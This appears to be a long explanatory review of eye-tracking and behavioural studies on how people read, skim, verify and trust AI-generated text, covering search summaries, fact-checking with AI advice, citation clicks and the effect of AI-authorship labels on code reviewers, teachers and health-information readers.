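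Two features of the rewrites pull in opposite directions. Longer and rarer words take more time to read. Predictable words take less, and the rewrites were more predictable. Researchers measure this with surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

*S*(*w*) = −log *P*(*w* | preceding words)

A word that is almost certain to come next has a surprisal near zero. The rewrites had lower surprisal, which should have sped up reading, but their predicted reading time per word still rose. The increase tended to be largest in the articles that the model had shortened most.

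The predicted difference of 3.5 ms per word is much smaller than the program's usual error. On passages it was not trained on, its estimate of the average time per word was off by 15 to 16 ms. Random errors of that size mostly cancel out over 496 articles, but a consistent bias would not. The program was also trained only on data from people reading human-written text, so it would not detect any effect of AI prose that such text could not reveal. Cekini and colleagues say studies with human participants are needed to settle the matter.

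### Why the results disagree

Copilot used fewer long words than the Danish authors, while GPT-5.6 Terra used longer words than the journalists. Kierkegaard is hard to read and news agency copy is written to be easy, so a model's ordinary, competent prose could well be simpler than Kierkegaard's and slightly harder to read than news copy. Both results fit the general rule that long, rare words slow readers down.

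Per Bækgaard, one of the Danish researchers, suggested to Brown that AI text may be easier to follow because models build sentences by predicting likely next words. In the news comparison, the rewrites were more predictable, as this explanation implies, but the predicted time per word still went up, which does not support the idea that they are easier to follow.

The two projects also looked at different quantities. The Danish team looked at the length of single fixations, while Cekini and colleagues predicted the total time on each word, which may include several fixations or none. If fixations became 10% shorter but readers made 11% more of them per word, the total time would hardly change. The same text can therefore produce shorter fixations and a slightly longer total time per word.

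Resulbegoviq and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of AI-generated text, images and video and found no consistent pattern in how people looked at the material. In one experiment, viewers made more and longer fixations on GPT-4o's Arabic subtitles than on professional ones. They also did worse with the GPT-4o subtitles on factual recall, cultural references and following the story, so in this case the AI text took more effort to read and conveyed less. In another study, students spent about as long on AI feedback on their writing as on a teacher's.

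Earlier studies of AI-generated news and other text generally found that it took more effort to read than human writing, according to *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026). In one of them, readers were barely better than chance at telling which articles AI had written, but computer models could predict the source from the readers' gaze and other bodily signals, so the two kinds of article affected readers differently.

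There may be no single answer, because reading ease depends on the type of text and how the model is set up. In EMTeC, a collection of eye movements on model-written texts (Bolliger, 2024), reading effort varied strongly across six types of text. Developers can also try to change reading ease directly, but asking for simpler text in the prompt often misses the intended level, according to *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation* (2026), which proposes using eye-tracking data to steer the model's output instead.

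### AI summaries above search results

Search engines now show AI text to people who were looking for something else. Allawati and colleagues gave 36 participants ten short scenarios, such as finding out how much the average American gives to charity each year. Each scenario led to a copy of a Google results page with an AI Overview (Google's AI-written summary) at the top and ten ordinary results below. Participants could open the results and take as long as they liked.

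On average, participants looked at the AI summary for 27.3 seconds and at the ten ordinary results combined for 14.8 seconds. The ordinary results contained 2.8 times as many words, so the difference in viewing time per word was even larger.

| Part of the page | Fixation time per word |
|---|---|
| AI summary | 170 ms |
| First ordinary result | 100 ms |
| Second ordinary result | 70 ms |
| All ten ordinary results | 34 ms |

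These figures divide the total fixation time in a region by the number of words there. People reading Guardian paragraphs in one of Cekini and colleagues' test sets spent about 193 ms per word. Participants gave the AI summary nearly as much time per word as people give a newspaper article they have been asked to read, and gave the ordinary results less than a fifth as much. The average doesn't show whether participants read the whole summary once or half of it twice, and time per word varied widely between people (standard deviation 107 ms).

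The kind of task mattered too. When participants only needed to find a fact, they spent 32.9 seconds on the summary and 13.5 on the ordinary results. When they had to understand a topic, they spent 25.9 and 18.5 seconds, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Allawati and colleagues treat this as an early result because the study had unequal numbers of the two kinds of task.

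The summary always had the best position on the page, so it is unclear how much of this attention was due to the text coming from an AI. In an older experiment that Allawati and colleagues use for comparison, a single direct answer at the top received 50% of the fixation time, compared with 59% for the AI summary. The first ordinary result got 31% on a page with no answer above it, 20% below the direct answer and 9% below the AI summary. The experiments used different people and pages, so the nine-point gap between the two kinds of answer may not mean much. Position does not explain everything, since people in another earlier study looked less at advertisements at the top of the page than at the first ordinary result beneath them. A fairer test would put a human-written summary in the same place.

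The group spent almost twice as long on the AI summary as on everything below it, although 12 of the 33 participants who answered written questions found it more trustworthy than the ordinary results. Fifteen found the ordinary results more trustworthy, and six had no clear preference. Eight mentioned a need to check AI summaries.

The study used AI summaries with the source links removed, so it can't show whether people check the sources. Removing the links may also have affected what participants said about trust, since four complained that the summary didn't cite its sources. The scenarios avoided health, medicine and politics, where people might have more reason to check. The experiment did not test whether participants noticed mistakes, so it is unclear whether 27 seconds of attention was enough to catch one.

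### What gaze can reveal about preferences

Developers train language models partly on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. Two projects examined whether eye movements contain extra information about those choices.

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded 24 people as they read pairs of answers and chose the better one. Each participant judged 30 pairs, and the answers averaged 58 words. Readers spent slightly longer per word on answers labelled as rejected than on preferred ones. The average difference was about a fifth of the standard deviation of the differences (an effect size of 0.2). If the differences followed a bell curve, the rejected answer would take longer per word in about 58% of pairs, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Longer words don't explain the extra time, because the preferred answers had longer words on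 average.

The labels came from the original dataset, OASST1, not from the 24 readers, so the result links one group's gaze to another group's preferences. It is also unclear how much the result has to do with AI text, because the abstract describes the answers as generated by a language model, but the paper later describes OASST1 as "human-generated".

Readers in this study were recorded as skipping about half of the words, while proficient readers of English usually skip about a third. First fixations averaged 340 ms, which is long for reading, so the software may have discarded many short ones and counted those words as skipped. The high skipping rate therefore may not mean that people skimmed.

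The texts in GREAT, the other dataset, did come from AI models. In *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 38 students, none of them native English speakers, read pairs of passages averaging 65 words each and rated which they preferred. They spent about 21 seconds on each passage, reading roughly 180 words a minute, and took no comprehension test afterwards.

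He and colleagues first predicted quality ratings that other people had given the passages. A measure of how predictable the wording was explained 9.2% of the variation in ratings, and adding eye movements raised this to 12.5%. They then tried to predict which passage the students themselves preferred, using only pairs where the preference was strong. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A model that used the text alone was right 60.1% of the time, and the best version with eye movements was right 63.9% of the time, or about four more correct predictions per 100 pairs.

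Even the direction of the effect depends on the measure. Passages with higher ratings received less total fixation time, but more time per unit of screen area and more backward saccades. He and colleagues had predicted less time per unit of area for better passages, so one of their main results contradicts their prediction, although they count it as support for the hypothesis. Longer looking alone therefore can't show whether a reader approves of a passage or doubts it.

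These results show that how people read a text gives some indication of whether they will like it, but not that readers can tell when it is wrong. Someone might prefer an answer with a false date because it is clearer or more complete, and if both answers contain the same false date, the choice between them won't show whether the reader noticed it. A reader may also linger on a disliked answer because its wording is clumsy, while an error in a smooth sentence may not slow them down. Neither project asked readers to look for factual errors, so neither can measure how often readers catch them.

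### Is AI text easier to skim?

Brown's article on the Danish study says that AI text is "easier to skim". This could mean that people tend to skim AI text more, or that they miss less when they skim it. The studies above provide only weak evidence on the first possibility and none on the second.

| Study | Readers | Text | AI model | Human-written comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RtR-AI* | 13 | Literary passages | Microsoft Copilot, presented in May 2025 | Original authors |
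| Cekini and colleagues | None (predicted times) | News articles | GPT-5.6 Terra, July 2026 | Original articles |
| Allawati and colleagues | 36 | Search summaries | Google AI Overviews, January 2025 | Ordinary results lower on the page |
| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | 24 | Short answers | Unclear | None |
| He and colleagues | 38 | Short answers | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude v1 and others from about 2023 | None |

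The claim rests on the smallest sample in the table. Strukelj and Niehorster's results suggest that the Danish readers' shorter fixations and longer saccades are only weak signs of skimming. A large drop in reading time is a much clearer sign. The predicted drop in the news comparison was only about 1%, but a program trained on ordinary reading would be unlikely to predict skimming anyway. People looking at AI search summaries did not seem to skim much either, on average.

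To find out whether skimmers understand AI text better than human text, researchers would have to give people AI and human versions of the same content, with too little time to read them in full, and then test their comprehension. If the content included errors, the same experiment would also show whether skimmers miss more of them in one version than in the other.

The age of the models is also a problem. Sofie Beier, another of the Danish researchers, told Brown that findings like theirs can go out of date almost immediately, and the team doesn't assume that its results apply even to later versions of Copilot. The only study in the table that used a 2026 model did not test human readers. For now, the evidence that AI text encourages skimming comes from one older system's imitations of three literary authors.

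## Where do people look when they have to judge whether an AI answer is right?

The readers in those studies had no particular reason to look for mistakes. People who have to judge an answer need to look at both the claim and the evidence that could confirm or refute it, so how much they look at the evidence gives some idea of how much they are checking.

Few researchers have recorded where people look when they judge whether an AI answer is right. *EMTeC* (2024), the collection of eye movements on model-written texts, cites only one earlier collection that used machine-generated text. For that collection, 20 Dutch-speaking students read an Agatha Christie novel in a human and a machine translation. Research on AI errors also tends to leave out how people check answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists several studies that measured whether people relied on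 a wrong answer but not whether they tried to verify it.

At least three studies have combined gaze recording, AI-written text and known errors, with 87 participants between them. Only one used longer prose. Storrusten, Modyanova and McCrory's *Identifying Trends In How Readers Evaluate Generative AI Writing* describes an experiment at Montana State University in which engineering students looked for errors in four papers, two by AI and two by a human author. The researchers recruited 17 students, but technical problems spoiled the data from the first two. An eye tracker recorded the students' fixations on the errors, but the abstract gives no results. With only two papers of each kind, it would also be hard to show that a difference came from AI authorship, because one paper's errors may be easier to spot than another's.

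### Matching a claim to its evidence

Checking is easiest when the claim and the evidence are on the same screen. In *Eyes Show the Way*, Maharaj, Saxena and colleagues (2023) recorded the eye movements of five people aged 21 to 25 as they read 500 short claims, each shown with a passage of about 92 words, and judged whether the passage supported the claim. The claims came from an existing dataset, not from a chatbot. The dataset's makers had taken sentences from the passages and altered some of them by rule, for example by swapping a name or adding a negation.

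The annotators first read the claim closely and memorised all of it or its key elements, such as numbers and names. They then scanned the passage from the first sentence to the last, looking for a match. They read likely sentences in detail and mostly skimmed the rest. To find matches, they relied more on similar wording than on similar meaning.

That is an efficient way to catch a swapped name, because the original sentence is in the passage and nearly all its words match the claim. It would probably work less well on an AI answer that paraphrases its source or draws on several paragraphs. It also can't reveal an omission, since the reader starts from what the claim contains.

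The annotators sometimes disagreed even on this simple task. Their kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.60, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they had used the two labels equally often, that would mean two annotators agreed on about 80% of the claims.

Translators who correct machine translation, a job known as post-editing, have been doing a similar task for much longer. They look back and forth between the original text and the machine's version, and the original contains nearly everything they need to judge the output. Eye-tracking research on this goes back at least to 2014, when *Gaze Behaviour on Source Texts* (Mesa-Lao, 2014) compared how people look at the original during post-editing and during translation from scratch.

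In a study by Alzahrani, seven people corrected two translations without knowing whether a person or a machine had produced them. Fixation durations suggest that participants generally put more effort into the original text, and slightly less into the translation, when the translation was a machine's. They may have had to check the machine's version more carefully against the original, but with so few people and texts, differences between the texts could also explain the result. Such measures may not reflect professional experience. In *Measuring cognitive effort in post-editing*, Rojo López, Vicente López and Hvelplund (2024) found no significant difference between professional and student translators in editing time or fixation duration.

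### Judging claims with right and wrong advice

The largest of the three studies tested what happens when an AI also offers a verdict. In *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 54 people 12 fact-checking trials each. In each trial, participants read a claim and some supporting evidence, then decided whether the claim was true. The material came from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

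Each participant had four trials with no advice, four with correct AI advice and four with incorrect AI advice, in an order that varied between participants. The researchers made the incorrect advice by reversing the recommendation while keeping its length and format similar. A 60 Hz eye tracker recorded gaze on three areas of interest: the claim and evidence, the advice panel, and the panel for answers and ratings. After each trial, participants rated their confidence and mental load from 1 to 7.

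| | No advice | Correct advice | Incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that were right | 78% | 77% | 82% |
| Confidence | 5.22 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Mental load | 3.56 | 3.18 | 3.38 |
| Gaze on claim and evidence | Most fixations and saccades | Fewest | More than with correct advice |
| Gaze on advice panel | No panel | Fewer saccades | More saccades |
| Gaze on rating panel | Most fixations; reached soonest | Fewer fixations | Reached latest |

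Participants looked at the evidence less and found the task easier when they had correct advice. With incorrect advice, they looked at the evidence more than with correct advice and took longest to move on to the ratings, which suggests that many of them noticed a conflict and went back to resolve it. The comparison with the no-advice trials is less informative because those trials had no advice panel to draw attention from the evidence.

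Participants were right 82% of the time when the AI was wrong (*q*<sub>0</sub>) and 77% of the time when it was right (*q*<sub>1</sub>). The difference was not significant, so as a group they showed no sign of over-reliance. The radiologists described earlier did far worse with wrong suggestions, but wrong advice was easier to resist in this experiment because the evidence was on the screen and half of the advice was wrong. Participants also had to say after each trial with advice whether they thought the AI was correct, which would have reminded them that it might not be.

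The advice raised confidence without making people more accurate. Confidence rose by 0.71 points with correct advice and 0.57 points with incorrect advice, and the difference was not significant. Someone reviewing these decisions could not have used the confidence ratings to pick out the trials with bad advice.

Each participant completed only four trials per condition, so their accuracy in any condition could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The five-point gap between correct and incorrect advice amounts to one extra right answer for every five participants. The sample was also skewed, as 48 of the 54 participants were women, 36 were aged 18 to 24 and only two were 35 or older. More than half described themselves as very or extremely familiar with AI. Older or less experienced users might respond differently to wrong advice.

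### How much gaze reveals about a reader's state

Sun and colleagues also tested whether models could predict from gaze whether a participant's mental load was high or low, whether their confidence was high or low, and whether their decision was right. They trained the models on all the participants except one, tested them on that person's trials, and repeated this for every participant.

The best models that used only gaze, trained on all three conditions together, predicted load correctly 66% of the time, confidence 67% of the time, and whether the participant's decision was right 79% of the time. Participants were right in about 79% of trials, so always predicting "right" without any gaze data would have scored just as well on decisions. Sun and colleagues nevertheless take the 79% figure as evidence that gaze carries robust information about whether a decision is correct.

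Another measure in the study, the area under the curve (AUC), largely avoids this problem. For decisions, it is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen right decision higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best AUC was 0.62 for decisions, compared with 0.69 for load and 0.67 for confidence. Gaze therefore gave some indication of how hard people found a trial and how sure they felt, but very little indication of whether they were right.

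The link between gaze and mental state also changed with the kind of advice. For load, the best AUC from gaze alone was 0.68 without advice, 0.60 with correct advice and 0.62 with incorrect advice. Sun and colleagues suggest that advice changes how people approach the task, and so what a given eye movement means. Without advice, participants have to work out the answer from the evidence, so a long look there probably means the evidence is difficult. With advice, they may be looking at the evidence to confirm a suggestion they already accept, or because the suggestion contradicts what they have read, so the same number of fixations can reflect quite different levels of effort.

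This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. Each condition had at most 216 trials, so differences of this size could be partly due to chance.

Adding a questionnaire about age, experience with AI and trust in technology improved some predictions. The best accuracy for load rose from 66% with gaze alone to 73% with both, but the questionnaire alone reached 68%. A tool that warned reviewers when they seemed to be checking too little would also have to determine whether the AI's advice was right in order to interpret their gaze, and if it could do that, it could simply flag the bad advice.

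### How checking changes after early errors

In most of these experiments each trial stands alone, but people at work may use the same system for months and learn how often it fails. *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (Rejc, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, examined a short version of this process. In the study, 18 people wore an augmented-reality headset while operating a laboratory juice mixer built to resemble an industrial machine. The headset displayed instructions from a language model in a chat window, next to a manual that was always correct.

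Participants completed three tasks in the same order. The assistant gave wrong instructions for three of the 16 steps in the first task and made no errors in the other two. The errors were plausible, but participants could find them by comparing the instructions with the manual or looking carefully at the equipment. Participants did not know beforehand that some of the guidance would be wrong.

Eleven of the 18 participants followed at least one of their three wrong instructions, and four followed all three. As a group, the 18 followed 21 of 54 wrong instructions, so the catch rate was about 61%. The share who followed the wrong instruction fell from 44% at the first error to 33% at the third, a difference of only two people.

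Average trust in the AI fell after the first task and did not recover, although the assistant made no further mistakes. Trust fell from 2.98 to 2.17 out of 5 among people who had followed none of the wrong instructions, and from 3.14 to 2.92 among those who had followed some. This would make sense if only the first group had noticed the errors, but the difference between the two declines was not statistically significant.

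People in both groups spent less time looking at the manual in the third task than in the first, so by the simplest measure they checked less after meeting errors. They also looked at the chat window less, probably because they were getting used to the equipment. An earlier study in the thesis, in which 18 other people did the same tasks with an accurate assistant, gives a more useful comparison. The figures for the assistant with errors combine Rejc's two groups, weighted by size.

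| Average gaze time | Accurate assistant | Assistant with early errors |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, first task | 151 s | 316 s |
| Chat window, first task | 224 s | 336 s |
| Manual's share, first task | 40% | 48% |
| Manual, third task | 99 s | 144 s |
| Chat window, third task | 176 s | 162 s |
| Manual's share, third task | 36% | 47% |

People who had met errors split their attention between the manual and the chat window, with nearly half going to the manual. They still did this in the third task, when the assistant was accurate again. People with the accurate assistant relied more on the chat window throughout. This fits the idea that early errors encourage people to keep checking. However, the two studies took place months apart with different people, and neither recorded gaze on these tasks before the errors began, so the people who met errors might have preferred the manual anyway.

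In the first task, Rejc found almost no relationship between how long participants looked at the manual and how many wrong instructions they followed (a rank correlation of −0.10, where 0 means no relationship). With 18 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Total viewing time also doesn't show whether someone consulted the manual at the three steps where it mattered. Participants could also work directly from the manual, so some of that time was probably not spent on verification.

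Participants with higher trust looked more at the chat window and less at the manual. The correlations were modest, at 0.33 and −0.33, and the significance tests appear to treat each person's three tasks as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. People who reported more trust after the first task had also followed more wrong instructions during it. Trust may have led them to accept the errors, or their trust may have stayed high because they didn't notice the errors.

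### Whether people open the cited sources

All the participants who judged claims in these experiments had evidence in front of them, but someone who reads an AI answer on the web usually has to open a source to find it. The cited source may not support the claim. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, compared 98,020 claims from Google's AI summaries with the cited pages and found that 11.0% were unsupported. The pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and the text that the researchers could retrieve did not address another 7.0%. An unsupported claim may still be true, but the reader can't confirm it from the source provided. A source's credibility had little to do with whether it supported the claim, so recognising a reputable name is a poor substitute for opening the source.

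Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) measured how often people open these sources, using the browsing records of 900 US adults. The participants made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025, and about 18% of these produced an AI summary. They clicked a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

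These figures are approximate. The researchers inferred clicks by checking whether the next address a person visited matched a link on the page. They collected the search pages in April, and the summaries could have changed by then. They counted only the first three cited sources, so they would have missed some clicks on others. On the other hand, when a link appeared both in the summary and among the ordinary results, they credited the click to the summary. None of this is likely to turn 1% into a large share.

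In a later paper on the same data, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) allowed for differences between people and for features such as search length, and still found that people were less likely to click ordinary results below a summary. They caution that browsing records can't show that the summaries caused the drop. Xu and colleagues cite stronger evidence from a randomised field experiment, in which AI summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

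Some of the 99% of readers who didn't click may have had no need to check the answer, because many searches are for something trivial and some readers already know enough to judge the answer. Others may have compared the summary with the extracts below it, as some of Allawati and colleagues' participants said they did.

Readers click citations much more often in some settings. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment with 37,561 readers who used the Washington Post's own search page in late 2024. Readers were randomly assigned to see either ordinary results alone or ordinary results plus an AI answer that cited up to five of the newspaper's articles. Those shown the AI answer clicked a cited article after about 14% of searches. That is many times the rate on Google, but people who search a newspaper's archive have often come to read an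 article. Lee and colleagues note that readers may also click to get more detail or fill a gap in the answer, not only to verify it. Clicks on ordinary results fell by 21 percentage points, so the citations partly replaced clicks readers would have made anyway.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. The students clicked references at a low rate on every system. The rate was highest for ChatGPT, at about 12%, and they hovered the mouse over its references at a rate of about 22%. They often agreed with an answer without looking at its sources, and were mostly satisfied with the answers even when a system's references were less accurate.

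It is unclear whether these rates are shares of answers or of individual references. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so if students clicked 12% of references, they opened about one source per answer, which is a reasonable spot check. If they opened a source for only 12% of answers, they judged most answers on plausibility or on what they already knew. Students might well have felt able to judge the answers to some questions unaided, such as why leaves change colour in the fall.

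## Does a label saying that AI wrote the text make reviewers more careful?

If readers seldom open the sources behind an AI answer, a label saying that AI wrote it might prompt them to check more. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) lists encouraging critical thinking as one aim of proposals to make such labels compulsory.

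To test whether a label works, researchers keep the material identical and change only what they tell people about its origin. If they assign the labels at random, a difference in behaviour must come from what people believe about the text. Comparing how people review real AI text and real human text can't isolate the label's effect, because the texts differ too.

Researchers can test a label's effect by putting a false AI label on human work, or by giving everyone AI work and telling only half of them where it came from. They can also compare AI with a source other than a human author. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care physicians a diagnostic signal about invented patients with possible urinary tract infections. They presented it to some physicians as an AI prediction and to others as the result of an ordinary dipstick test,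 with the same stated accuracy.

### False AI labels on human code

Khojah and colleagues recruited 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations in two European countries, with an average of seven years in the industry. Each reviewed four pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague examines before they are added. Each pull request was a single Python file of about 77 lines, and participants had up to ten minutes to review it. The code came from versions of two popular open-source projects from before October 2021, so that people had written all of it.

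Two of the four files each participant saw had one or two passages labelled as AI-generated. The label was a comment that gave the name of a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI, a date, and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. The editor also highlighted the whole passage. Khojah and colleagues rotated the labels across seven passages, from two to 25 lines long, so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw the same passage without one.

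Participants looked longer at labelled code when it took some time to review, but the label made little difference to very short or simple passages. On a six-line passage with nested conditions, the label added about 5 seconds (33%) to an average of 15. On the 25-line passage, it added about 15 seconds (60%). The statistical model's main estimate is about 39% more fixation time, with a 95% interval from 9% to 75%, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

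Khojah and colleagues called the reviews longer but no more thorough because the average saccade stayed at roughly 85 to 110 pixels with or without the label. But saccade length is a poor test of thoroughness, as the experiment with Swedish readers suggested. Someone who reads a passage twice at the same pace doubles the fixation time without changing the average saccade length, and rereading is a normal way to be thorough.

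The longer fixation time is not clear evidence of extra care either, because the label also included the prompt. Fourteen participants said they had used the prompt in their review. Some treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth to check the code against it, while others read it first as documentation. Unlabelled code had no prompt, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being told that an AI wrote the code from the effect of having a short description of what the code should do. A fairer comparison would include a description with the unlabelled code too.

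Participants also knew from the briefing that company policy required a label on any code from the chatbot, which implied that a human had written the unlabelled code. Some of the difference may therefore come from participants taking less care than usual with unlabelled code.

In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 reviewers said they had applied the same criteria to all the code. One engineer with 12 years of experience said "I just decided that it's all code". The other 12 reviewers had changed what they looked for, depending on how much they trusted AI. Those with more trust expected sound logic and poor style, so they concentrated on readability and consistency with the rest of the code. Those with less trust concentrated on logical errors, which they expected automated tests to miss. A label could therefore lead a more trusting reviewer to spend longer on a passage but be less likely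 to catch a logical error in it.

A game developer said complex code attracted extra suspicion because a person who wrote something strangely complicated probably had a reason, while the same code from an AI just looked strange. This fits the longer looks at complex passages, though it is one person's account.

The study's biggest gap is that it doesn't report whether anyone caught more errors. Khojah and colleagues put faults into the files, such as a wrong variable or function call, to make the reviews realistic. But they told participants that their performance would not be assessed, and they did not score which faults people found. Participants wrote comments and chose whether to approve each file, so someone could in principle still count the faults they caught.

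### Earlier studies of machine-made code

Researchers tested similar labels before language models became common programming tools. *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020) studied patches, which are small changes that fix bugs. Automatic repair tools had made all the patches, but the researchers presented some as the work of people. Khojah and colleagues report that when reviewers thought a patch was machine-made, they looked less at the code and more at the tests. Saccade length did not differ significantly in that study either.

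Shifting attention to the tests, rather than looking longer at everything, may be sensible because a test can show whether a patch works without the reviewer having to follow the author's reasoning. But it helps only if the tests cover the fault, which they don't for a silent defect.

In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, Huang, Leach and colleagues varied the apparent author of pull requests. Participants were less likely to accept those that seemed to come from machines, but they may have rejected more good changes as well as bad ones.

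*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the only code study here that measured success, and it was small. In it, 28 people, mostly students, worked on three Java programs containing code from GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. The researchers had written prompts that led Copilot to make mistakes, and the programs contained 12 bugs. They told half the participants that Copilot had written the code and told the other half nothing about its origin. All the participants could use Copilot while they worked.

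| Average | Told it was AI code | Not told | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 57.7% | 44.6% | 0.042 |
| Fixation time per task | 254 s | 207 s | 0.050 |
| Time reading the task instructions | 49 s | 67 s | 0.029 |
| Self-rated effort | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.042 |
| Uses of code-tracing features per task | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.078 |
| Uses of Copilot per task | 11.2 | 6.1 | 0.093 |

The informed group fixed about 1.6 more of the 12 bugs per person. They did better on eight bugs, the same on three and worse on one. They also looked for longer and put in more effort. This is the best evidence in these studies that knowing AI is the author can help people deal with errors.

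The evidence is still weak. With 14 people in each group, a few unusually able participants could produce a gap of this size. Tang and colleagues made many comparisons, and several of their results are significant only at the looser threshold of *p* < 0.10. The informed group also tended to use Copilot more, so some of the extra fixes may have come from asking it for help rather than from closer reading. Every piece of generated code contained at least one bug, so the study can't show whether the informed group would also have changed code that was already correct.

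One explanation Tang and colleagues offer is that informed participants paid more attention to the prompts, which appeared in the files as comments. This is hard to assess because the reported ratio of time on code to time on comments was higher in the informed group (0.233 against 0.179), which would mean that they paid relatively less attention to the comments. The paper may have inverted the ratio, because as printed it implies that both groups spent more than four times as long on the comments as on the code.

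Of the 14 people who got no notice, 11 said afterwards that they had not realised an AI had written the code. Without a label, reviewers may therefore make the same assumptions about AI code that they normally make about a colleague's.

### Teachers and a wrong grade

A much larger experiment found an effect in the opposite direction. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, surveyed 1,339 teachers across Greece with an average of about 20 years' experience. Each saw one piece of student work in their own subject with a suggested score of 5 out of 10, and entered the grade they thought it deserved. The survey randomly attributed the suggested score to either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system.

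The score was always wrong. A list beside the work marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect. In the harsh version four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2. The main outcome was the distance between the teacher's grade and the fair one:

gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

A teacher who simply kept the suggested 5 would have a gap of 3 in either version.

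| | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "algorithm" | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh score (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient score (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the score was too harsh, teachers left a 22% larger gap if they thought it came from an algorithm. That figure is based on the difference after adjusting for the teachers' subject, region and other characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. For lenient scores the difference was not significant, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect in either direction. A combined analysis found that the effect of the AI label differed between harsh and lenient scores.

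The label affected teachers' scores less than the suggested score did. Counting the ticks would have given a gap of zero, but the average gap was well over a point in all four groups. Whoever they thought had made the suggestion, teachers removed about half of the three-point error when the suggested score was harsh and less than about 40% when it was lenient. Some may have had reasons not to count every answer equally, but most of the failure to correct the score would have remained if nobody had mentioned AI.

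The experiment also tested only part of checking, because the list of correct and incorrect answers let teachers see that something was wrong without reading closely. Goulas and colleagues designed it this way to measure reluctance to overrule the AI. The median teacher finished the whole survey in about seven minutes, and no real student's grade depended on it.

Teachers were neutral to negative about AI grading. On a scale from −5 to +5, they averaged 0.03 for belief that AI can grade fairly, −1.03 for willingness to let it grade, and −1.33 for how ethically acceptable they thought this would be. They were more relaxed about other uses, and 48% used AI tools at least weekly to prepare lessons. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, said that "Distrust didn’t make them more vigilant" (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*).

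Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh score made the algorithm seem competent, so teachers were more willing to let the score stand. Their analysis attributes 73% of the label's effect to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. The percentages add up to more than 100% because the researchers tested each explanation separately and the ratings overlap. Teachers rated the human grader's ability above the algorithm's in both versions, although by less when the score was harsh, which is difficult to reconcile with the suggested explanation. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made. Goulas and colleagues call this part of the evidence suggestive.

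The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. In the other groups it was small and not significant. Some of the differences between groups are uncertain, so the results don't establish that technically confident teachers are worse overseers.

### Health answers with true and false labels

The code and grading experiments varied only the label. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding trust toward human versus AI-generated health information*, varied both the label and the real author. They took health questions that certified professionals had answered and had GPT-4 answer the same questions at similar length. They then labelled the answers as coming from "Human Professionals" or "Artificial Intelligence", regardless of their real source, and didn't tell participants that labels could be false.

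In an online survey, 142 people each read six answers. In a separate laboratory study, 40 people each read 12 answers while the researchers recorded their gaze, heart activity, skin conductance and skin temperature. Participants rated their trust in each answer on 13 items, which the researchers averaged into a score from 1 to 5.

| Real author and label | Survey | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Human, labelled human | 4.01 | 3.67 |
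| Human, labelled AI | 3.76 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4, labelled human | 4.07 | 3.92 |
| GPT-4, labelled AI | 3.87 | 3.78 |

People trusted GPT-4's answers slightly more than the professionals' answers, but they trusted any answer less if it was labelled as coming from an AI. Both effects appeared in both studies and were small, at no more than about a quarter of a point. Survey participants said they liked the clear structure and simple wording of AI answers, and valued the training and accountability of professionals. When the labels were truthful, the two effects partly cancelled out. Human answers then scored higher than AI answers in the survey, but lower in the laboratory.

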